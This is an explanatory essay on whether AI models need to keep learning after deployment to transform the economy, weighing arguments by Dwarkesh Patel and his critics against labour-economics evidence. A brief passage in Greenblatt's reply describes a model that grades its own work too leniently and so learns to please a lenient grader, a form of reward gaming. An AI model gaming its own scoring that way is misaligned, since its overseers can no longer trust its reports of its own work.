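# Does AI need to learn after deployment to transform the economy?

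## What exactly is being claimed?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text, and now also takes actions on a computer, using patterns it has learned from an enormous number of examples. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. With few exceptions, these models stop learning when their developers release them. Customers may correct a model for six months, but it stays the same until its developer replaces it with a new version.

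People disagree about whether AI needs to learn after deployment to transform the economy. One camp argues that much of a worker's usefulness comes from learning on the job. It expects software that can't do this to take over some tasks but not replace whole workers, so the large economic effects must wait for systems that can. The other camp expects larger models, longer inputs, frequent new versions and time for slow-moving firms to adopt them to be enough. The two camps often misunderstand each other because "learning", "general AI" and "economic transformation" each have several meanings.

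### How developers make a model, and why they freeze it

The program contains a neural network, made up of layers of simple processing units joined by connections. Each connection has a number, called a *weight*, that sets how strongly one unit acts on the next. Training adjusts the weights, and they hold whatever the network has learned.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts, divides model development into stages. In *pretraining*, the developer runs billions or trillions of examples through the network. With text, the network predicts the next fragment of a document, and after an error an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and produces a model with broad knowledge but no particular aptitude for work. Developers build that aptitude in *post-training*.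 They may train the model further on chosen examples of good answers, or use *reinforcement learning*, in which the model attempts a task and receives a score, and the algorithm changes the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely.

A *reinforcement learning environment* is a practice setting with automatic scoring in which a model trains before release. Building these environments has become an industry, and for the newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people who work in or around it. One environment might be a working copy of Excel, where the task is to turn raw data into a table of revenue by region. An automatic grader compares the result with a reference solution. The training algorithm then compares many attempts at the same task and reinforces whatever distinguished the successful ones. If every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails,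 there is no difference to reinforce. A single task usually costs between $200 and $2,000. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) describes the laboratories as trying to "bake in" skills this way.

Current models stop learning before they are deployed. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) summarizes their life cycle as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. A *frozen model* is a deployed model whose weights do not change while people use it. Developers gather feedback from use, but they put it into the next version, which they train and test privately. Sources differ on how much of the earlier training each new version repeats. *Deep Continual Learning in the Foundation Model Era*, by Kanan, Mundt and colleagues, calls retraining from scratch the prevailing practice, whereas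 the Oxford Martin report describes lighter updates that skip pretraining.

Developers have several reasons not to let a model keep learning after release. One is *catastrophic forgetting*, the loss of earlier abilities when a network trains on new material. Another is that users could corrupt the model. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* points out that malicious users could easily make a model racist if it updated on every piece of user feedback. A released version also accumulates test results, security reviews and outside approvals, and *In-Cell Learning* (2026) points out that each applies to one exact set of weights. If the model kept learning, its weights would change and those records would no longer describe it.

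### Monday and Tuesday

In a June essay, Patel (2025) imagines hiring an AI video editor and asks when it could know his channel as well as a human editor would after six months. The difficulty of learning the channel would already show in the editor's first two days.

On Monday morning, a producer uploads an interview, and the AI editor returns a clip that opens with two minutes of greetings. She replies that clips for this channel should open with the guest's boldest claim. The editor recuts the clip, and that afternoon it opens the next one correctly without a reminder.

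The model's weights are the same as before, but its *context window*, the text and other input it can take into account at one time, now includes the correction. The application resends the whole conversation with each new message, as *Context Windows Aren't Memory* explains, so the model still had the correction when it cut the second clip. *In-context learning* means doing a task better because of information in the window, without any change to the weights. The improvement is real, but the window is finite, and video fills it quickly. Patel estimates in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* that an hour of video takes up around a million tokens, the small units in which models take in their input. According to Transformer, the windows of several leading models held one to two million tokens in early 2026.

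On Tuesday the producer opens a new session. The context window is empty and the weights haven't changed since Monday morning, so the first clip opens with greetings.

### Three places to keep a lesson

The producer could have saved Monday's correction in the context window, in an external memory or in the weights. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning in Transition*, treat these as layers with a consistent trade-off between them. Writing to the context window takes little compute and anyone can inspect the result, but recall is unreliable and space runs out. Updating the weights takes a lot of compute and the result is hard to inspect, but the information persists and the model can use it without being prompted. External memory falls between the two.

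Using the window means keeping Monday's session open, or pasting its transcript into Tuesday's. This works until the window is full. The software then typically replaces the older material with a summary, which may leave out the reason behind a correction.

*External memory* consists of notes, files or databases that a frozen model writes and reads back in later sessions. Anthropic's *Memory tool* lets Claude create, read, update and delete files in a directory that outlives the conversation. Anthropic also added a scheduled process, called dreaming, that reviews past sessions and tidies the stored notes (*New in Claude Managed Agents*, 2026). An AI editor could write down "open on the guest's boldest claim" on Monday and read the note on Tuesday before making its first cut. The note must still enter the context window to have any effect, because a model with fixed weights can adapt only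 through its input (*Memento-Skills*, 2026). External memory can therefore fail if the model doesn't fetch the right note, or if the producer's taste can't be expressed in a sentence.

The remaining option is to train the model on Monday's exchange, so that Tuesday's editor opens the clip correctly without a note. Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026), in *Learning on the Job*, say this requires an organisation to have training infrastructure and test every update, and risks making the model forget things. (They sell a memory system, but these drawbacks are not controversial.) Successful training also doesn't guarantee that the model can use what it learned. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) cites earlier work in which models could recite a newly stored fact more readily than they could combine it with other knowledge. Mistakes are also hard to undo. An organisation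 can delete a bad document, but the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative likens removing a bad lesson from the weights to brain surgery.

Some deployed models do learn this way. Patel says the code-completion model in the programming tool Cursor updates on more than 400 million requests a day, but it learns only which suggested edits programmers accept. He knows of no model that learns different things for different users.

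*Continual learning* here means lasting improvement from experience after deployment, without the loss of earlier abilities. Patel reserves the term for changes to the model's weights, while Hou and colleagues also apply it to memory files and libraries of saved skills. A company that counts memory files can therefore announce continual learning, and a critic who counts only weight changes can deny that it exists, without contradicting each other.

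The human benchmark is *learning on the job*, which means getting better at a particular position through practice, feedback and knowledge of the workplace. Regular retraining is different, even when the training data come from real work. For example, an AI developer could collect successful coding sessions every month and train its next model on them. In *Continual Learning is not Continual Midtraining*, the blogger nathom grants that this might produce a very strong programmer but denies that it could automate whole jobs, because better general knowledge of the world is not the same as knowledge of the situation at hand.

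How much a worker can learn from one producer's remarks depends on *sample efficiency*, which is how much a learner improves per example or attempt. Patel puts the sample efficiency of models in training at about a millionth of a human's, though they do far better within a session. Unlike an apprentice, software could also benefit from *pooled learning*, in which a developer combines what many deployed copies have learned into one model. In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, Patel acknowledges that this is harder than giving each customer a private set of changing weights, but he expects laboratories to solve it eventually.

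### "Pattern matching"

Critics often say that frozen models merely match patterns. They mean, roughly, that these models recombine statistical regularities from their training data, so they must fail in situations that differ from that data and cannot learn from the failure. In *Continuous Learning In LLMs Is An Oxymoron*, Pagidyala describes a "frozen statistical predictive engine" that no added memory can turn into a learner.

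"Pattern matching" is a loose label. Everybody accepts it in the sense that these systems learn patterns from data, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* says before describing abstract features that the network applies to material it has never seen. That description doesn't imply any limits on what the systems can do. People on both sides of the present dispute contest the label in its dismissive sense. Patel, who thinks the lack of continual learning is a huge problem, read the intermediate working of two 2025 models and concluded that they were "actually reasoning". His two views are consistent, because a person who can form no new memories may still reason perfectly well for an afternoon. The property at issue is that the models are "frozen", and the argument does not need the theory of intelligence that "pattern matching" adds.

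### Three claims

People who say that AI must learn after deployment may be asserting any of the following:

- (A) General AI, meaning a system with roughly the full range of human intellectual abilities, needs learning after deployment.
- (B) Large economic effects need learning after deployment.
- (C) Frozen models cannot help to build their own successors.

Whether A is true depends heavily on how general AI is defined. If general AI must be able to do whatever a person can do, and people learn on the job, then A is close to true by definition. Hou and colleagues define general intelligence roughly this way, but they count notes as learning, so a frozen model with good enough notes might still qualify. If general AI only has to solve, within a session, any problem that a capable person could solve, then A is an open question.

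A can be true even if B is false. Transformer quotes the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz as saying that models stuck near their current level, without continual learning, would still have "a transformational impact". B can also be true without A, because a frozen model might meet the session-length definition of general AI and still be of limited use to a firm whose work depends on unwritten habits and knowing its clients for years.

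If A and B are true but C is false, the large effects still wait for learning after deployment, but the wait may be short because frozen models would help to invent it. Two replies to Patel's June 2025 essay argue roughly this. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, expected superhuman programming to speed up research so much that flexible learning would follow within the year. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt thought that AI would probably automate AI research in full before it matched the best humans at learning on the job. C could also be true and B false, if frozen models were useless for original research but could still handle invoices and customer complaints across the whole economy. It is harder to argue that C is true and A is false, since a frozen model with general intelligence ought to be able to do AI research.

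Taken literally, C is already false. *The Continual Learning Opportunity*, by the investment firm Flybridge, cites a June 2026 report from Anthropic that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's codebase, which clearly counts as help. It is still unclear whether AI can also help with the ideas, in particular with finding a working method of learning after deployment.

### How large is a large effect?

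B says nothing definite until someone says how large "large" is. The effects people have in mind form a ladder:

1. **AI revenue in the hundreds of billions of dollars a year.** This counts what customers pay. Some of it merely replaces spending on older software, and none of it shows that the customers got more done.
2. **One extra percentage point on yearly productivity growth.** Productivity is output per hour worked. If it grows by 3% a year instead of 2%, then after ten years an hour of work yields about 10% more than it otherwise would have.
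3. **The automation of a quarter of white-collar jobs.** In June 2025 Patel guessed that, if AI progress stopped on the spot, the loss of white-collar employment would stay below this figure.
4. **The automation of nearly all knowledge work.** Trenton Bricken, a researcher at Anthropic, had told Patel on his podcast to expect the automation of white-collar tasks within five years, even if progress stalled.
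5. **Economic growth of 20 to 30% a year.** An economy that grows by 2% a year doubles in 35 years. At 20% it doubles in just under four, and at 30% in less than three.

B may hold on some rungs and fail on others, because a job consists of many tasks and AI may be able to do only some of them. Suppose a human video editor divides her week equally among ten tasks, and AI takes over five of them without using any of her time. Her output can at most double. If AI takes over nine, her output can rise tenfold, but she still has a job doing the tenth. The tenth is a *bottleneck task*, one that AI cannot do and that limits the gain from automating the others. A frozen model can still earn a great deal of revenue from the other nine. But the fourth rung allows for hardly any tasks that AI cannot do, so if the tenth task takes six months of familiarity with the channel, the model's inability to learn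 matters far more there than on the first rung.

Low figures on any rung could also be due to *adoption lag*, the delay between a technology becoming able to do something and firms using it widely. Patel dismisses this explanation as "cope" for abilities that the models lack. Aggregate figures cannot show which explanation is right, because they can be equally low whether few firms have adopted a capable system or many have tried an incapable one.

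## Why might a worker who cannot learn on the job be of limited use?

Since the aggregate figures fit either explanation, the case for a missing ability has to come from a closer look at work. Patel based his on his own experience. By 2 June 2025, when he published *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, he had probably spent more than a hundred hours building small tools for his podcast with language models. He wanted them to rewrite automatic transcripts to read well, pick out clips to post, and help him write essays. He rated the models "5/10" at these tasks, even though short, self-contained jobs that involve only text should suit a language model as well as any work does.

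A new human assistant might also start at five out of ten, but it bothered Patel that the models stayed there. He could keep rewording their standing instructions, but this brought far less progress than his human editors had made by noticing many small things for themselves and thinking hard about what the audience liked. He kept paying a person to do the transcripts, although Anthropic's best model at the time could technically do them.

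### The argument in steps

Patel makes his argument in prose, across several essays. Set out in steps, it runs roughly as follows:

1. Human workers are valuable mainly because they build up knowledge of the job, examine their own failures and improve with practice. Raw intelligence matters less.
2. Much of what they learn is peculiar to one firm, one person or one day, so developers cannot economically train it into a model before release.
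3. The weights of a frozen model keep nothing of what happens in a session.
4. Notes, instructions and summaries cannot carry enough of it into the next session.

Therefore a frozen model may do many of the tasks in a job, but it cannot hold the job as an employee would.

The third step describes how nearly all deployed models work. The first is a claim about people, and a podcast studio is weak evidence for it. It also depends on workers starting with room to improve, because an assistant who arrives at nine out of ten has less need to learn. Ryan Greenblatt, whose reply to the essay is discussed below, also objected to the wording, because most people count learning quickly on the job as part of intelligence. He accepted a difference between the intelligence that an IQ test measures, where feedback comes fast, and the kind that shows over months. The two are closely correlated in humans,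 but models are relatively worse at the second. So an employer who picks a model for its exam results doesn't get a quick learner as well, as they usually would by hiring a clever graduate.

That leaves the claims about notes and about training in advance, and most of the dispute is over those.

### Can notes stand in for practice?

Patel illustrates the limits of written notes by imagining saxophone lessons in which each student gets one attempt. When the first student makes a mistake, the teacher sends her away and writes down what went wrong. The next student reads the notes, tries to play Charlie Parker without any practice, and fails, after which the notes get slightly better. In Patel's August 2026 version, the line of students is endless and they write the notes themselves. He thinks no text they could write would let a later student play well on the first try, because at some point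 the experience has to go into a brain. He expects the same of many workplace skills, and doubts that AI can do whole jobs as competently as people if it can only leave itself text files between sessions.

For example, when he writes an essay with a model, its suggestions for the first four paragraphs are bad, so he rewrites them. His rewrites show it what he wants and its suggestions become good, but it loses what it has learned about his style when the session ends. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, condenses a long session into a summary. Afterwards it would often undo an optimisation that he had worked hard to find with it, because the summary had left out the reason for the change.

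Zvi Mowshowitz responded to the essay in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning* and thought both problems looked fixable. Patel could give the model a collection of his past rewrites at the start of each session. A programmer could explain an optimisation in a comment beside the code, as programmers already do for one another, so that the model would see the reason for it before removing the code. Mowshowitz didn't know whether this second method worked yet. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, knew of nobody who had thoroughly digitised the context of their job in a form that a model could easily read. By one model's estimate, everything he had published in the newsletter came to only 500,000 tokens, which would have fitted into an existing context window, but he had never tried giving it all to a model.

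Patel's failures show that the notes he had were not good enough, and his critics had not tested most of their fixes when they proposed them. The saxophone example is meant to settle the question in principle, but I don't think it can.

Each student in the queue is a beginner, but a released model is more like a professional saxophonist playing with a new band. A page of notes on which songs the singer falls behind the beat in would help her a lot. A new employee also spends much of the first six months adapting existing skills to a particular workplace.

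Playing an instrument is also a motor skill, and people are bad at putting motor skills into words. Only some office work is as hard to describe. An editor can write down "Open on the guest's boldest claim", but may not be able to explain how to tell which claim is boldest. In that respect, an editor's taste does resemble a musician's tone. Patel excludes software engineering, which he calls "very text-based", from his worry about summaries. The claim that notes fail is therefore more convincing for work that depends on perception, taste or unwritten habits than for work that already leaves a full written record.

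In June 2026 Patel gave examples that require no motor skill: building a business, winning court cases, trading profitably for a day, and helping a candidate win an election. The objection about saxophones doesn't apply to these, but they illustrate a different difficulty. A campaign takes months to produce a result, and nobody can rerun the election a thousand times to find out which move won it. That is a good reason to doubt that a developer could train the skill in advance, but a capable model might still learn it from a well-kept campaign diary.

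Mowshowitz was not sure that the saxophone analogy held even for an actual saxophone. Someone teaching a model can give it millions of tokens of instruction, build tools for it, and return it to the same starting state as often as necessary. Mowshowitz was confident that, with enough attempts and the right equipment, he could write a program to make a robot play the instrument essentially perfectly. This would be engineering rather than learning, though an employer who only wants the music might not care. But the engineering takes a lot of someone's time, and he granted that it would have been a poor use of Patel's.

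### The biologist's slides

Patel's best example of work that developers cannot train AI to do in advance comes from a dinner he described in December 2025. A biologist there said she expected AI to take a long time. When the others asked what it would struggle with, she said her recent work had involved looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that image classification was a textbook problem and that his field could easily train for it.

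Patel argues that a laboratory would need one training pipeline to teach an AI to recognise macrophages on its own slides, another for its next unusual task, and so on, and that these pipelines would cost more than they saved. A human assistant needs only some explanation and a little practice. He says a worker does a hundred things a day that require judgement or knowledge picked up on the job, and that these vary from person to person and, for each person, from day to day. He concludes that no fixed set of skills could automate even a single job.

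This claim is too strong, as he has since acknowledged. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The data black hole at the center of AI*, from June 2026, he gives bank tellers and travel agents as examples of jobs so predictable that older technology automated them. He also grants that software engineers, analysts and accountants share common tasks within their professions. A developer can train a model on these tasks once, very inefficiently, and spread the cost over billions of sessions. He says that how much of a job lies beyond such training "depends on the job". A more defensible premise is that many jobs contain a good deal of local work, though how much is an empirical question.

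The argument about cost could also stop being true. In the macrophage example, the training is possible but too expensive for one laboratory. If a model could gather the examples, run the training overnight and check the result for a few dollars, the laboratory would get its classifier, even if no one had worked out how humans learn. In 2025 Patel considered a similar idea, in which a model takes general feedback, invents practice problems from it and trains itself on them. He thought it sounded really hard, and doubted that it would work across different kinds of task and feedback.

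### Greenblatt's reply: a gap of degree

Greenblatt agreed with much of the essay. He too put the middle of his forecast for drastic change around 2032, thought learning on the job was very useful, and doubted that AI would automate white-collar work on a massive scale without further progress. He disagreed with Patel's view that reinforcement learning is unlike the deliberate, adaptive way people learn.

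In his account, people learn by doing something, noticing whether it went well or badly, and adjusting. They judge the result themselves or hear from a colleague how it went. He suggests that the adjustment resembles an update in reinforcement learning. A developer could therefore train a model on the same two signals, comments from other people and its own judgement of its work, without building a special environment for every sub-task.

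Greenblatt gives two reasons why this works worse for models at present:

- **Self-checking.** A learner must be able to tell whether it has done well, and its judgement must hold up while training pushes it towards whatever that judgement rewards. An AI editor that grades its own clips, and grades them too kindly, will learn to make clips that please a lenient grader.
- **Sample efficiency.** People learn more from each attempt, partly because they can work out what caused the success or failure. This matters most when feedback is rare, as it usually is in an office.

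He regards both as differences in quantity, and said models and training methods were improving on both. When another reader asked for evidence that the training methods themselves were becoming more sample-efficient, he conceded that there wasn't great public evidence, but pointed to the companies' strong incentives.

Even a difference of degree in how efficiently workers learn can keep someone out of a job. The millionfold gap in sample efficiency that Patel cites compares the estimated 200 million or so tokens of language that a person takes in between birth and adulthood with the tens to hundreds of trillions that leading models train on. At ten trillion tokens, the gap would be fifty thousandfold. That is still enormous, and an employer with six remarks to give cannot make up for it by giving more. But the comparison concerns pretraining, so it is weak evidence of how well a trained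 model uses those six remarks within a session.

Greenblatt estimated that a human lifetime involves perhaps 3 × 10²³ elementary operations of computation, and expected AI training runs of 10²⁷ soon, more than 3,000 times as many. If a model learned as efficiently as the best humans and used about as much computation as a brain, such a run would produce something vastly superhuman almost at once. He inferred that models will either remain less efficient than people or use more computation on each example. He thought they could still become very capable by practising in many environments and learning from much more data than any person sees.

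Greenblatt was more optimistic about Patel's own chores. He thought some simple extra training on examples, with a bit of reinforcement learning, would probably solve them, and that a model might even run the process itself, though nobody had yet turned this into an easy product. A small piece of evidence comes from the sponsors' notes to Patel's November 2025 interview *Ilya Sutskever*, which credit the data company Labelbox with generating "the exact data" he needed for a tool that rewords transcripts to read like essays. The notes are advertising, so they don't show how well the tool works. If it does work, Greenblatt was right that custom data would solve the task. But a specialist company had to supply that data for one chore at one podcast, which is similar to the macrophage problem.

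Greenblatt's last objection was that most useful tasks were limited by something other than learning on the job. In software engineering, he said in June 2025, models working alone could not match a human given three hours, usually because they were confused or bad at carrying out long tasks. He thought AI developers had easier gains to pursue first, which would explain why they had done little work on learning after deployment. Models have since gone far beyond three hours. This makes the dispute easier to test, because when a capable model still can't take over a job, missing local knowledge is a more likely explanation than it was in 2025.

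### Two other diagnoses

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs the company Safe Superintelligence, told Patel that he was right to emphasise continual learning. But Sutskever thinks the underlying problem is that models "generalize dramatically worse than people", so what they learn in one situation helps them too little in others. He compares a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique with one who practises for 100 hours, also does very well, and will probably have the better career. He says models resemble the first student, but to an even greater degree. If he is right, allowing weights to change after release would not be enough, because a model that generalises poorly from its training would also generalise poorly from what it learns at work.

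Sutskever also thinks people learn mathematics and programming better than models do, even where models perform better than the average person. Evolution might explain why people learn to move and see so well, because their ancestors did those things for hundreds of millions of years, but it can hardly have prepared them for these subjects. He therefore infers that humans have a better general method of learning rather than only inherited advantages. He says he has opinions about what that method is but can't discuss them freely. His view supports Patel's argument where the saxophone example is weakest, because it extends the human advantage to desk work, although it is an expert's judgement rather than a measurement.

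Part of the method may be a *value function*, a running estimate of how well things are going. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, a model may take thousands of steps before it receives a score. A chess player who loses a piece knows at once that something has gone wrong, and a teenager learning to drive can sense without a teacher how badly she is doing. A value function is similar to Greenblatt's self-checking. Sutskever expects value functions to make training more efficient, but says that anything they can do can be done without them, only more slowly. He sees poor generalisation as the deeper problem.

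Sutskever also thinks a finished mind that already knows every job is the wrong goal, because humans lack a huge amount of knowledge and rely on continual learning. He imagines releasing something like a "superintelligent 15-year-old", an eager student who would then learn to be a programmer or a doctor. He sees learning on the job, the ability Patel thinks today's models lack, as a large part of what a general intelligence would be.

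Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, makes a more radical argument in Patel's *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview. He argues that language models are the wrong place to start. They learn what a person would say in a given situation, and he doesn't accept that this amounts to predicting what will happen in the world. In his view, they also have no goal of changing anything outside themselves, so nothing in ordinary use marks a reply as right or wrong, and they can't learn from their failures.

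Patel answered that developers now give models goals through reinforcement learning, and that models solving hard problems notice when an approach is failing and try another. Sutton replied that mathematics is a special case, because one can compute the consequences of assumptions but has to learn the consequences of actions in the world. His objection looks weak against a model in training, which may receive a score for booking a flight or fixing a program. It applies better to a released model, which receives no such score and whose weights would not change if it did.

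Sutton's *big world hypothesis* is the most general form of the claim about local knowledge. He argues that the world is far more complex than any mind in it, if only because it contains so many other minds. Every agent therefore has to rely on approximations and keep adjusting them to its own part of the world. He told Patel that people become useful at work because they encounter the particulars of their own situation, such as their colleagues and what those colleagues like, and nobody could have taught them all of that beforehand. In a later conversation, Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he uses his hosts as an example, saying that he cares what they are thinking and that no simulation could generate that data for him.

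The hypothesis is plausible, but it leaves open where the learning must be stored. An assistant could ask what its employer is thinking and write down the answer. Sutton holds that such lessons belong in the model's weights, and that systems that learn from experience will eventually replace those built on human text. But Patel sees no reason why language models can't be the base for such learning. Their disagreement affects how long it might take to build AI that learns on the job, since developers can add this ability to existing models if Patel is right, but will have to abandon much of their present approach if Sutton is.

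### From jobs to the economy

Even if every premise is true, the conclusion is only about jobs. To extend it to the economy, Patel must also assume that AI can have large effects only by filling positions as people do. Rohit, a reader whom Mowshowitz quotes, asked whether firms might instead find a different workflow for the labour that models do provide. Mowshowitz expected this to happen over time, as people built around what the models can do and stopped trying to fit them into "human-shaped holes".

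The argument therefore has little force against the smallest degrees of economic transformation. Patel accepts that training models on common tasks creates enormous value, so revenue in the hundreds of billions is consistent with his view of frozen models. Automating tasks alone could also add a percentage point to productivity growth.

The argument is incomplete for the third rung, a quarter of white-collar jobs. Suppose ten people do similar work and a frozen model does half of each person's tasks. It can't hold any of the ten jobs, but five people could now do the remaining work. Whether the other five stay depends on how much more of the work customers want once it is cheaper. Patel is willing to bet that demand for human software engineers will be higher in 2028 than in 2026, largely because AI complements their work. He may be right, but models' inability to learn doesn't establish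 that demand will rise.

The argument is strongest on the fourth rung, nearly all knowledge work, because there it needs only one bottleneck task in most jobs. But it has to be a task whose lessons can't be captured in notes and that nobody can cheaply train an AI to do, so the argument depends mainly on the second and fourth premises. If either fails across most office work, the conclusion fails too.

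### Two dates

In June 2025, Patel forecast when AI would gain two abilities, choosing years on which he would take an even bet. For 2028, he chose AI that can do his small business's taxes from start to finish as well as a competent general manager could in a week, including finding receipts on different websites, emailing people for missing invoices, and filing the form. For 2032, he chose AI that learns any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a human, like the video editor who knows the channel after six months.

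Patel gave reasons for the first date. A model must work for hours on such a task before anyone can score the attempt, and developers have little recorded computer use to train on. He judged that computer use in 2025 was about where language had been with GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, and language models had taken four years to get from there to GPT-4. He had less evidence for the second date. He saw no obvious way to add continuous learning to existing models, but seven years is a long time in this field, since the first GPT had only just come out seven years earlier.

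Patel's even-odds date for AI to manage a messy, week-long project is about four years earlier than his even-odds date for AI to learn like an employee. So if AI successfully prepared a tax return in 2028, that would not refute his view. It would show that the limit of what AI can do without learning on the job lies somewhere between a well-defined week of work and a position held for months.

Mowshowitz was inclined to bet that both would come sooner than Patel predicted. He argued that tax work breaks down into small steps that are easy to check, and that the human standard is not high. His own accountants, at a prestigious firm, once forgot to include his city tax. Daniel Kokotajlo gave even odds that AI would be capable of flexible learning by the end of 2028.

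In December 2025 Patel predicted that a lab would probably release something called continual learning within a year, and that reaching the human level might take another five to ten years after that. By June 2026 he was describing how an early version could work at the end of 2027. An AI would work alongside someone for a week and then receive a thumbs up or a thumbs down. After a thumbs up, the developer would train what the AI had learned into the base model. That date is earlier than Patel had seemed to think possible a year before, but such a system would still fall far short of an editor who changes how she works after a single remark.

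## How much of a human worker's value comes from learning on the job?

Patel's argument began from the claim that workers are valuable mainly because they learn the job. Labour economists have measured how much people improve at work, though seldom in jobs like those of his editors. They call the skills and knowledge that make a worker productive *human capital*, and Gary Becker, who did much to develop the idea, divided it into two kinds. *General* human capital, such as the ability to edit video, is useful to many employers, while *firm-specific* human capital, such as knowing how a particular producer likes a clip to open, is useful to only one. Patel's argument is stronger if more of a worker's improvement is firm-specific.

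In 1962, Kenneth Arrow gave *learning by doing*, the rise in productivity that comes from experience in production, a central place in the theory of economic growth. *Toward an Understanding of Learning by Doing* (Levitt, List and Syverson, 2012) recalls the ironworks at Horndal in Sweden, where output per hour rose about 2% a year for 15 years without any new investment, or roughly a third in total. Jovanovic and Nyarko (1995) report gains elsewhere ranging from a few percentage points in some activities that people do alone to as much as tenfold in group work such as assembling airframes. They also warn that much apparent learning by doing is the result of costly investment at the start, such as training courses and extra engineers.

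### Installing windshields

Learning is easiest to measure when people work alone and produce something countable. Shaw and Lazear (2007), in *Tenure and Output*, used records from Safelite, then the largest installer of car glass in the United States, whose installers typically drove to a customer and fitted a new windshield. The records run from January 1994 to July 1995 and include 1,225 workers tracked from their first month. Shaw and Lazear compared each worker's output with that same worker's earlier output, so the departure of weak installers doesn't inflate their estimates of learning. This mattered because, under hourly pay, people who left within six months had produced 37% less in their first month than those who stayed.

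Shaw and Lazear report that windshield installers' output was 53% higher after a year on the job than at the start. That figure averages separate estimates for two pay schemes. A single regression on all the new hires gives a steeper learning curve for those who started on hourly pay. They installed 42% fewer windshields in their first month than they would once fully experienced, 24% fewer in the second, 15% fewer in the third and 9% fewer in the fourth. Weiss found that newly hired production workers also improved quickly at first and showed no noticeable gains after six months.

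Some of the rise in output at Safelite may have come from effort rather than learning. The company was moving from hourly wages to payment per windshield, and workers who started on the new scheme began only 35% below their later level. Shaw and Lazear allow that the hourly workers may have tried harder as they saw what longer-serving colleagues earned. Output also fell after the second year, which they attribute more to boredom than to lost skill. Because all the data come from one company, Shaw and Lazear can't separate what workers learned about Safelite from what they learned about installing windshields. Installers do move between glass companies, though, so a good part of what they learned was probably useful at other companies too.

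### A new worker every day

The Safelite curve can be used to estimate how much output is lost to forgetting. If the company replaced an installer at the end of every month with an equally able newcomer, it would always have a first-month worker and would lose 42% of what an experienced installer would produce.

If the company replaces the installer once a year, the loss is the average gap between a new installer's output and an experienced one's over the first twelve months. Output rises from 58% of the experienced level in the first month to 99% in the twelfth and averages about 90%, so the company loses about 10%. There are no daily figures, but an installer is unlikely to do better on the first day than the average for the first month, so the loss from daily replacement is probably at least 42%. When installers are paid per windshield, the same calculation gives losses of at least 35%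 for daily replacement, 35% for monthly and 5% for yearly.

A frozen model without notes is like a worker the company replaces every day. The loss from forgetting is clearly large, but its size depends on how long a lesson lasts. At Safelite, keeping workers for a year instead of a month would recover about three quarters of the loss.

The figures also suggest that Patel's premise is too strong for this job. An installer in their first month has learned little but already produces more than half as much as an experienced one. Employers accept a lot of inexperience when avoiding it would cost more. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023), for example, cites industry estimates that 60% of contact-centre agents leave each year, at a cost of $10,000 to $20,000 per agent. A model that never improved beyond the level of a new starter could still be worth using if it were cheap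 enough.

But a percentage of output is a poor measure of the value of learning in jobs where newcomers can't do the same work at all. A new installer fits the same windshields as everyone else, only more slowly, whereas a law firm wouldn't let someone run a trial on their first day. If employers assign some tasks only to workers who have learned on the job, a worker who doesn't learn can leave a bottleneck task undone, and a curve like Safelite's would understate the loss.

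### Where a car plant kept its knowledge

Levitt and colleagues studied a plant that had just redesigned its cars, rearranged its assembly line and reorganised its workers into teams. Their data cover nearly 200,000 cars over one production year and record every defect at several hundred points on the line. In mid-August the average car had about 70 defects. Eight weeks later it had about 20, and by the end of the year about 10.

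The fall followed a simple rule, which economists have found in many factories:

defects per car = A × E^β

Here E is the number of cars the plant has already built, A is a constant that sets the starting level, and β is the learning rate. Levitt and colleagues estimated β at about −0.3. Each doubling of E therefore cut defects by about 19%, and each tenfold increase halved them. Adding the passage of time to the equation didn't explain the improvement, so the gains seem to have come from building cars.

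Seven weeks into production, the plant started a second shift, whose workers had spent one week watching the first shift at their stations. The second shift had fewer defects than the first from the beginning, and over the year its defect rate averaged 5 to 10% lower. This suggests that the knowledge was not mainly in the heads of the first-shift workers. If it had been, the newcomers should have started with many more defects.

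Other evidence from the plant supports this. Stations that produced many defects by day also tended to produce many at night, when different people worked at them. Levitt and colleagues also calculated that keeping absences fairly low all year would have reduced defects by only about 1%. They concluded that much of the knowledge gained at the plant was in its equipment and organisation, for example in adjusted tools or redesigned workstations. In the version published in 2013, they add that workers were an important channel for learning even though they didn't retain most of the knowledge.

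This is encouraging for people who think notes can make up for a frozen model's inability to learn. An organisation can evidently improve a great deal and pass the benefit on to workers who weren't there when it happened. Changes to equipment and procedures can also serve the same purpose as notes. A redesigned workstation prevents a mistake without anyone having to read about it, and an office can do something similar by correcting a template or adding an automatic check.

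The second shift did have advantages that a file doesn't provide. Its workers were people who could spend a week watching skilled coworkers, and Levitt and colleagues can't completely rule out that the workers learned the lessons that way. But this is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the second shift did better than its teachers.

A more serious difficulty appeared when the plant introduced new versions of the car. The second version started with far more defects than the first then had, and took four weeks to catch up. The third never caught up, averaging about 16 defects per car in the last twelve weeks, against about 8 for the other two. All three versions shared a platform, and the workers were by then experienced, but much of the knowledge built up at the plant did not carry over, and somebody had to find the new problems. Workers who couldn't learn might have kept building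 the first car well but struggled with the third unless someone else did the learning for them.

### Knowledge that nobody can write down

Some of what people learn never gets into a manual because they can't put it into words. Michael Polanyi described this *tacit knowledge* in 1966, remarking that we know more than we can tell. Most people can recognise a friend's face, for example, but couldn't describe it well enough for a stranger to pick the friend out of a crowd.

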